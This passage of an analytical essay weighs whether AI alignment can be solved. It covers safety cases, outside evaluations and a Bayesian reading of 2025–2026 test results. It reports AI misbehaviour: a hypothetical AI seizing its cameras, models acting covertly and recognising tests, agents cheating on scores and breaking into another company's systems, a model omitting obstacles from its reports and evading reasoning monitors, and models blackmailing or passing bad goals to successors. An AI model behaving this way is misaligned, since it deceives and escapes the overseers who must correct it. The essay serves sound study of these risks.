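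Christiano considers a method in which an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plans that would get high ratings. In his failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and makes them show something more pleasing than anything that could really happen. He thinks this is fairly likely eventually but far from certain. The possibility is enough to rule out the method for his purposes, because he wants one that works even in the worst case.

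His standard limits what we can infer from his refutations about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose he rejects 20 methods, and each has a 30% chance of failing in the way he describes and no other flaw. Each method would have had a 70% chance of working, yet he would have refuted all 20. A pessimist who cites refutations of this kind also needs to say how likely each failure is.

Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which he and others couldn't come up with a plausible story of failure. This differs from the chance that humanity survives, because developers might ignore such a method or apply it badly, and a less ambitious method might work well enough even if he found none. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter.

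Many people told him that 50% was far too optimistic, since any method must surely fail under some conditions. He answered that he would have given a much lower figure ten years earlier and had made a lot of progress since. He also thinks researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or see clearly why they can't. He admits that these are intuitions and that it would be crazy to be confident based on them. He says a major reason for doubt is that alignment is much less precisely defined than most mathematical problems.

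For a method that passes, he expects at best some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a flaw, not a proof of safety. How much confidence those years justify depends on how often the search would miss a flaw. Suppose 20 of 100 promising methods are sound. If years of searching would miss the fatal flaws in 30% of the other 80, then 24 flawed methods would survive along with the 20 sound ones, and a surviving method would have a 45% chance of being sound. If the search missed only 5%, the chance would be 83%. Nobody knows the real figure, and people who think alike may all overlook the same flaw.

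A method that survived attempts to refute it would still need code, data and testing. Christiano expects this practical work to be far larger than the theoretical work, and says experiments could reveal failures nobody foresaw.

### How far a refutation reaches

The story about the cameras counts against one design. Several other proposals try to repair that design by training AI assistants to help people judge a plan, such as by pointing out consequences they missed. Christiano looked for a story that would defeat all of these proposals. Training might give the AI a picture of the world too complicated to break into pieces that an assistant could explain. The AI would then know things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running, and people would have no way to access that knowledge. This is a problem for every method that relies on breaking the AI's reasoning into pieces,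 but not for methods that access the knowledge another way.

He then considered an approach that tries to avoid the problem by searching only for pictures of the world that people can understand. His first story of how it could fail involved an AI that simulated the world atom by atom. That story was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself in full detail. He replaced it with a less extreme version that he thought could happen. A refutation can therefore contain a mistake too, and fixing it may or may not save the proposal.

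To refute every design at once, a critic needs an argument based on something all the designs share. Christiano says that explaining why alignment is impossible would be a second kind of success, but that he hasn't yet seen a good reason to believe it is impossible. Some people think computer science already provides such a reason.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. Doing what the program's makers intend looks like such a property, so it seems to follow that nobody can verify that an AI is aligned.

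The trouble with this argument is that it applies equally to adding two numbers. A program could take two whole numbers and first check whether every even number from 4 up to the first of them is the sum of two primes. If so, it would give the correct total, and if not, the total plus one. Mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century that there are no exceptions, and computers have found none up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved it. So nobody knows whether this program always adds correctly, even though it would pass any test anyone has time to run. But an engineer who needs a calculator can write a program that only adds the numbers, and prove that it works.

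Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that judges all programs, but designers need only one program that they can verify. They have managed this for some quite complicated software. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification says. The proof took about 20 person-years.

The reply refutes the claim that verified alignment is impossible, but it doesn't show that developers can verify the systems they are building. Developers choose a training process rather than writing a modern AI system line by line, and that process produces a network of billions of numbers that nobody designed for easy checking. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a network of fixed size that reads inputs of limited length, because in principle someone could try every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about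 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 words, which is far too many to try.

A proof also covers only what people can state precisely. The seL4 team could define correct behaviour for an operating system, but nobody has precisely defined what an AI's makers intend. The seL4 proof also assumed that the hardware worked as described. In 2018, researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors that could leak secrets even from software that contained no mistakes. A superintelligence might find similar flaws that no one has described.

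### Can experts recognise a good proposal?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. If alignment is like this, people could ask AI systems for hundreds of proposals and pick out the good ones.

Yudkowsky doubts that people could tell whether an AI's alignment proposal would work. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that people have great trouble telling whether he or Christiano is making more sense, though both are sincerely trying to help and not to deceive anyone. A proposal from an AI that was trying to deceive people would be even harder to judge.

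Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, fears that people will accept bad proposals too easily. He says the histories of philosophy and cryptography show that people readily believe informal arguments that look good but have hidden flaws. Christiano agrees that people make such mistakes but says that recognising a good cipher is still clearly easier than inventing one. Dai answers with the example of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, which cryptographers still can't prove is secure. He guesses that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort they had already spent learning what makes a cipher good.

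The competition that produced the encryption standard AES attracted 15 entries. Cryptographers found a serious weakness in one of them, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it, while the winner has survived about 25 years of attacks. Experts could tell the weak cipher from the strong one because they had spent decades breaking other ciphers and learning from the results. Alignment researchers can learn the same way from existing AI systems, but they have no failed superintelligence to study.

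Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, pointed out that wrongly rejecting a good proposal does limited damage if AI systems can produce many more, but accepting a bad one could be fatal. Suppose one proposal in 100 is good. If evaluators accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, only 8% of the proposals they accept will be good. If they are strict enough to accept just 10% of the good ones and 0.01% of the bad ones, 91% of those they accept will be good. Leike thinks it unlikely that people could be that reliable on their own, but he is fairly optimistic about people working with AI systems that help them find flaws.

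Another participant argued that this hope is misplaced because only a tiny fraction of the proposals that look good can actually be good. Christiano objected that the same argument would apply to proposals from people, and that it leaves out how skilled the evaluators are. He agrees that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he thinks good work soon becomes the easier way to pass if the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics.

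In an essay on using AI to do alignment research, Carlsmith argues that how well people can evaluate the research depends on its type. He is optimistic about work that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, since science has a good record of evaluating such work. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it, and he notes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is good. People also judge work partly by who produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because she knows how professors write and check such books. She would have much less to go on if an AI had written it, and even less if the AI might be sabotaging its work.

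Carlsmith's distinction suggests that experts judge untested proposals less reliably when the question is conceptual. They can probably tell whether a method reduces deception in existing models. But whether the improvement would carry over to a superintelligence is largely a conceptual question, so their judgments about it deserve less trust, whether they approve of the method or reject it.

### If the decisive trial comes only once

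Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that people may get only one chance to align the first system able to take over the world, but they disagree about how much anyone can learn beforehand. How useful that learning is depends on whether good behaviour carries over once a system has real power. Suppose a system has passed 3,000 tests, and there is a 30% chance that its behaviour will change when it has that power. If a change would lead to catastrophe 80% of the time, the risk from this source is 24%. Another three million tests of the same kind would leave the risk at 24%, because they would only improve the estimate of how the system behaves without power. To reduce the 30%, researchers would need to understand something about why its behaviour would change, or test a series of systems that come gradually closer to the dangerous one.

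People have sometimes succeeded at a difficult task on the only attempt. The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, had to unfold itself where no repair crew could reach it, and NASA counted 344 parts or steps whose failure could have ended the mission. If each had worked with an independent probability of 99.9%, the chance of complete success would have been 71%, so the engineers either made most of them more reliable than that or were lucky. They could test the parts on the ground, they knew from physics how space would affect them, and they delayed the launch by years when tests went badly. Yudkowsky could fairly say that the engineers had the easier problem, because an AI might behave better when it knows somebody is testing it, which a telescope can't do.

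Failures of existing AI systems have so far left people time to respond. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then cut off the training of its most advanced models from the live internet and tightened its monitoring, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This is the kind of learning Christiano expects. Yudkowsky's argument also implies that people will recover from the failures of systems too weak to prevent it. Since we would expect this recovery under either view, it is only weak evidence for one over the other.

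### A danger nobody can safely test

The claim that AI would cause human extinction is hard to test scientifically because a direct experiment could prove it only by killing everyone. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether researchers could study it with simplified models instead. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction, but take no position on whether AI would cause it.

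They explain their approach with a story about a rocket. Alice points her rocket at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved. Alice and Bob can't settle the argument with a model in which the Moon stands still, however accurate the model is otherwise.

In the same way, a useful model of AI extinction has to include whatever the argument for extinction relies on:

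- It can't treat ideas such as "human" and "harm" as ready-made labels, because the argument says they are hard to define.
- The AI must be able to take apart almost anything in its surroundings.
- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The AI must have some way around restrictions, such as persuading people, copying itself, breaking the barrier or doing something its designers didn't foresee.
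- The people who build the model must have tried to make it reasonably accurate.

Each requirement makes the model more complicated. Experts can find the best strategy in a simple game and prove it is the best, but they can't do this for anything that resembles the real world. Experiments with more realistic systems may require building powerful AI, which would increase any danger that exists. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk of human extinction from AI, if it is real, might be invisible to current scientific methods.

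Their conclusion is tentative, and they leave open the possibility of splitting the problem into parts simple enough to study. Physicists once dealt with a comparable danger by calculation. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others correctly worked out that the reaction would lose heat too quickly to spread. They had a tested theory and laboratory measurements to work from, whereas nobody has a theory of AI goals as good as the nuclear physics of 1945. Even with much the same nuclear theory, physicists underestimated the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954. It was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

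If Kovarik and colleagues are right, the lack of a demonstration isn't reassuring, but people who are 99% sure of catastrophe can't cite a demonstration either. Their hypothesis is also weaker than the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because it concerns goals pursued without limit and doesn't say that any real system would pursue a goal that far.

### Safety cases

Regulators who approve an aircraft or a nuclear plant also can't observe every situation it will face. In several such industries they ask for a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given way. Developers then have to argue that one system carries a tolerable risk in one setting, which is more manageable than showing that a method always works.

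*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that strong controls would prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers say it is safe. The first argument stops working as AI becomes more capable. The third relies on the system's alignment, so it runs into the difficulties with testing and judgment, and the fourth relies on the alignment of the advisers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on experience from the wider field of safety assurance and calls for AI researchers to rethink the foundations of their safety cases.

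In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a system earns rewards for completing tasks. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

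OpenAI's procedure deliberately relies on flaws being easier to find than safety is to prove. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team must write a dissent to each safety case, looking for flaws and estimating the risk separately. The training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. One good objection can therefore stop a run if a leader is willing to act on it despite the company's wish to continue.

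In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the plan a good list to aspire to and far better than current practice. But he doesn't think carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence, and he worries about the habit of listing risks one by one. A long list can look complete when it isn't, as the shortened diagram of car faults did to the people who studied it.

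By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It also said it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it relies heavily on isolating and monitoring its models. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is mainly an argument from control. If it succeeds, it will show that OpenAI can contain these particular models, not that an alignment proposal works.

OpenAI also brought in outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

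1. Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests don't provoke subversion.
3. Models haven't attempted it during use inside the company.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The evidence for the second and third claims will be mostly an absence of bad behaviour, and the strength of that evidence depends on the fourth. If a model attempts something bad three times, and each attempt has an independent chance of being detected, monitors that catch 90% of attempts would miss all three about 0.1% of the time, while monitors that catch only 10% would miss all three about 73% of the time.

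OpenAI later proposed that companies should have to show adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed level of ability. The proposal left open who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI wants the requirements for the first level to focus on whether people can monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

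## What tests of alignment methods have shown, and how far they should move us

Most of the failures on the pessimists' list are judgments that a method would fail. Researchers have also tried methods on existing AI systems, and many of these trials went well in 2025 and 2026. The trials can't show what would happen with a superintelligence, but they are evidence, and we can estimate how strong it is.

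### Tests that went well

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that they had tried to train two OpenAI models out of covert behaviour, such as withholding information from a user or secretly breaking a rule. They taught the models written principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. In 26 tests that differed from the training, one of the models, o3, acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

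The models often wrote in their reasoning that a task was probably a test, and the researchers found that believing this made the models behave better. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in 0.4% of all tests, it misbehaves in 2% of the tests it doesn't recognise. That rate is still low, but it is five times the measured one and might be the better guide to ordinary use.

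The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It also describes a study in which models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. So tests can miss harmful changes even when no model is hiding anything.

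In a larger experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems do the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, teams of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten bad behaviours in a small open model, one at a time. These included lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent read the literature, chose a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score on three to five public tests of the behaviour. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

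The agents reduced all ten behaviours. Their best methods also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about, in nearly all the simulated conversations with a hostile user, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

That comparison favors the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to improve it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The people who ran the study also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

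In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it brought that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This resembles the plan to use weaker systems to align stronger ones, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten behaviours.

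Two related projects also had good results. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced flattery and political bias in language models with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents beat human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

Anthropic's blog titles the ten-behaviour study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's own title, which limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, is more accurate, because an agent can only improve a score if somebody has already built a test. When the agents worked on a single test instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is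 harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems where people judge the results poorly, because the researchers' errors could go unnoticed.

### Tests that went badly

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Press reports said that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, and OpenAI later said it had held the model back to meet its safety standards. The break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier was a more serious failure, because it affected a company outside the test.

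According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

thezvi thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve. One could also take them as a sign that alignment methods had kept pace with a more capable model. The other findings favour the gloomier interpretation, since a good score is worth less if the model can tell when it is in a test.

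The shelved release is also ambiguous evidence. It is bad news about the model, but OpenAI's tests caught the problem before the model reached the public. We would expect some failures like this even if alignment were going fairly well, and a developer that never reported any would be either very good at alignment or not testing thoroughly enough.

### From test results to likelihood ratios

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that methods like today's, improved step by step, will either work on a superintelligence too (the tractable view) or stop working at that level (the failure view). Suppose someone starts by giving the two views even odds, and thinks a typical test on present models has a 0.9 chance of going well if the tractable view is right and a 0.6 chance if the failure view is right.

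A success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and raises her credence in the tractable view from 50% to 60%. A failure has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, and lowers it to 20%. A failure moves her further because she expected a success, which she gave a 75% chance before the test. Her expected credence after the test was therefore 75% of 60% plus 25% of 20%, or 50%. This has to equal her starting credence, because if she could foresee that testing would make her more hopeful on average, she should already be more hopeful.

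One failure therefore outweighs three successes. If the four results are independent, they leave her at about 46%.

The results for the ten behaviours in Chen and colleagues' study should be treated as correlated, because the same kind of agent followed the same procedure each time and tests already existed for all ten behaviours. If the correlation is 0.6, the ten results count as about 1.6 independent ones, and she ends up about 65% sure of the tractable view. If she counted them as ten independent successes, their combined ratio would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and she would be 98% sure.

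The next table gives illustrative probabilities for the main results of 2025 and 2026. Each row starts again from 50%.

| Result | Probability on the tractable view | Probability on the failure view | Likelihood ratio | Credence in the tractable view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training greatly reduces covert behaviour in tests | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 56% |
| Automated researchers reduce all ten measurable behaviours | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 55% |
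| A leading developer shelves a model after alignment tests | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 38% |
| Agents break into another company's systems | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 33% |
| A new model gets similar scores but recognises more tests | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 38% |

If all five results were independent, they would lower her credence from 50% to about 23%. But the last three all concern one developer's models within a few months, and they may have the same cause. If she counts them as a single result with a ratio of 0.5, her credence falls only to about 44%. Neither figure is close to the certainty that people on either side sometimes express.

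The failure view's column is the hardest to fill in because pessimists disagree about how present models should behave. The next table keeps the tractable view's number at 0.9 and changes only the failure view's number.

| Chance of a good result on the failure view | Credence after a success | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.85 | 51% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

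An optimist may remember pessimists who seemed to expect trouble much earlier, and choose 0.3. A pessimist who has always thought that weak systems would behave well may choose 0.9, but then neither a success nor a failure should change her view, so she can't cite this year's incidents in her favour. After seeing the results, both will be tempted to pick the row that suits them. We can trust their choices more if they wrote down their probabilities before the test.

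### The charge that the argument can't be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in effect accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of reasoning in the way the last row describes. They wrote the essay in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they run Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all valuable work.

They argue that a theory about present training methods ought to predict something about present models. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a superintelligence, but if the theory makes predictions only about superintelligence, nobody can show that it is wrong before the danger arrives. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and that the two have always claimed afterwards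 that the new evidence fitted their theory.

Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody would believe that without specific evidence. The comparison relies on our long experience of coworkers, who hardly ever poison anyone. We have no similar experience of AI systems with the power to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a reason for distrust that doesn't apply to the coworker. Developers trained the model until it said friendly things, so it would say them whatever its goals were.

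The two do offer some evidence about present models. Their book's online appendix lists six cases, including models that blackmailed someone, cheated at coding tasks or drove users to delusion, and they say their theory of "alien drives" predicts these cases. Barnett and colleagues answer that all these behaviours are rare and recognisably human. But a model that learned from human writing would probably misbehave in human-sounding ways under either theory, so the fact that it misbehaved at all is more informative than the style of its misbehaviour, which has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

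If misbehaviour supports the failure view, good behaviour has to count against it at least a little. Suppose a model would have a 20% chance of misbehaving in a particular trial on the failure view and a 2% chance on the tractable view. Misbehaviour would then favour the failure view by 10 to 1, while good behaviour would favour the tractable view by only 98 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. So it can be consistent to treat a few bad cases as strong evidence and friendly conversation as weak evidence, but not to treat friendly conversation as no evidence. Ten independent trials without misbehaviour would favour the tractable view by nearly 8 to 1, though ten trials that would all miss the same kind of misbehaviour would count for much less.

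Some commenters on the essay defended the book. One thought its evidence was fairly weak but meaningful, and found it hard to trust people whose business is speeding up AI. Another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky and Soares to hold the opposite opinion. These incentives are a good reason to check what both sides say, but we can't tell from them which side is right. The second commenter also argued that anyone who says AI could be dangerous in the ways people are dangerous is no longer making the book's argument, because the book predicts goals unlike ours. That is a fair point about the book, but a system with human-like ambitions could still be dangerous if it became powerful enough to act on them.

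A better answer to the charge is that some people worried about AI have made predictions that evidence could count against. In early 2024, for example, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a talk about three ways training could produce dangerous goals and estimated the probability that each would be catastrophic, as he describes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025).

| Possible cause of dangerous goals | Probability in early 2024 | What Hubinger had seen by late 2025 |
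|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict huge amounts of text | 5–10% | Hardly any sign of it, so he lowered the figure to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character | 10–15% | Several cases, all easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks that reward gaining power | 20–25% | Too little training of this kind to tell |

If we take the middle of each range and treat the three causes as independent, the chance that at least one would be catastrophic was about 37% in 2024. Lowering the probability of the first to 3% and leaving the others unchanged reduces the total to 34%. The total fell only slightly, even though Hubinger's estimate for the first cause fell by more than half, because he had never expected most of the risk to come from that cause.

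Hubinger's list shows that parts of the case for catastrophe can lose support when the evidence goes against them. It doesn't fully answer Barnett and colleagues, who were criticising a particular book. Hubinger's numbers are also far below 99%, and someone nearly certain of catastrophe needs to have made predictions at least as clear as his.

### Is alignment being solved?

Hubinger thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. He would find it hard to choose between trusting the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, and those of an average person. He is still very worried because he thinks developers have met only the easy versions of the alignment problem.

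People can still read what a model has done, see whether something is wrong, correct the model and try again. The misaligned models Hubinger knows of have also been easy to catch, because they wrote down their bad reasoning and misbehaved openly in invented scenarios. He expects both advantages to shrink as models do work too complex for people to follow and get better at hiding their goals. If he is right, present methods would do well in tests whether or not they will work later. His view is therefore close to the 0.85 row of the earlier table, where a successful test hardly changes our confidence.

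An optimist replied to him that alignment is easier than people expected, because developers can fail many times and learn from their failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls. He argues that new models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far been only somewhat better than their predecessors, so no single model will suddenly be able to overpower everybody. He also concludes that each well-aligned model can help supervise its successor. Barnett and colleagues also expect many intermediate stages. They think AI systems will spend time in Microsoft's position, hard for anyone to shut down but unable to take over the world. They add that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding and patching problems.

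Hubinger agrees that a single new model probably won't be able to take over the world directly. He worries that developers will use a misaligned model to help build the next one. The misaligned model could then pass its goals on to its successor and leave the takeover to a later, more capable system. The optimist's plan works only if every handover goes well, or if people at least notice when one doesn't. If each of ten handovers independently had a 99% chance of going well, all ten would go well about 90% of the time. With a 95% chance each, that falls to about 60%. Developers could improve these chances by learning from earlier handovers, but they can't learn from failures they don't detect.

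The essay that put alignment at 10–20% done falls between these two positions. It estimated that people had spent 3,600 to 27,000 person-years on the problem, with a middle value of about 10,000, counting part-time work and some research on how neural networks learn. If 10,000 person-years is 10–20% of the job, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000. That fits the essay's ranking of alignment between the steam engine, which it estimates took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of safety work, and Apollo, which it puts at more than three million, including earlier rocketry. Language models produced most of these estimates, which varied widely between attempts.

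A percentage like this is useful only if the remaining work resembles the work already done, and the hardest part may still be ahead. Hubinger and the essay could agree on every test result so far and still disagree about how much work remains.

### Observations that would separate the views

Test results should change our confidence most when they are much more likely on one view than on the other. Suppose a good result has a probability of 0.8 on the tractable view and 0.2 on the failure view. Someone with 50% confidence in the tractable view should then move to 80% after a success and to 20% after a failure. Researchers could look for results like these before anyone builds a superintelligence.

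| What researchers could do | Expected on the tractable view | Expected on the failure view |
|---|---|---|
| Train models on tasks lasting months, such as running a business, then try to correct or stop them | They accept it | They resist, or only pretend to accept it |
| Plant a bad goal in a model and ask another team to find and remove it | Teams keep succeeding as models improve | Teams succeed with weak models and then begin to fail |
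| Give a well-aligned model a great deal of further training on other tasks | Its good behaviour lasts | Its good behaviour fades or becomes a pretence |
| Compare tests a model recognises with tests it doesn't | The difference stays small | The difference grows with each new model |
| Have people and a weaker model supervise a stronger one, then let experts check its work | Supervision keeps working as the gap widens | More and more serious errors get through |
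| Predict before training how a model will behave in new situations | Predictions become reliable | Models keep surprising their makers |

The experiment with months-long tasks matters most to Hubinger, who gave that danger his highest probability. He thinks researchers can start studying it now by deliberately creating small versions of it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that researchers call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies that biologists study. Because the researchers created the fault themselves, they can tell whether a method removed it. But a planted fault may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises in ordinary training.

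If models recognise nearly all tests, it will become harder to compare how they behave when they recognise a test with how they behave when they don't. Developers can then watch how models behave in real use, a method that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Results from people outside the companies would be more convincing, since developers benefit from good scores. Besides Apollo Research, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors of the company's models.

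Some of these observations will come too late to help if models become dangerous at about the same time as the views begin to predict different results. A pessimist can also explain away any good result by saying that the model was still too weak. She could prevent this by saying now at what level of ability she expects the trouble to start. For example, she might name the ability to run a company for a year without help. If a model that can do this still lets its owners correct it, she should lower her estimate of the chance of catastrophe. An optimist should also say in advance how much he would raise his estimate if the model resisted.
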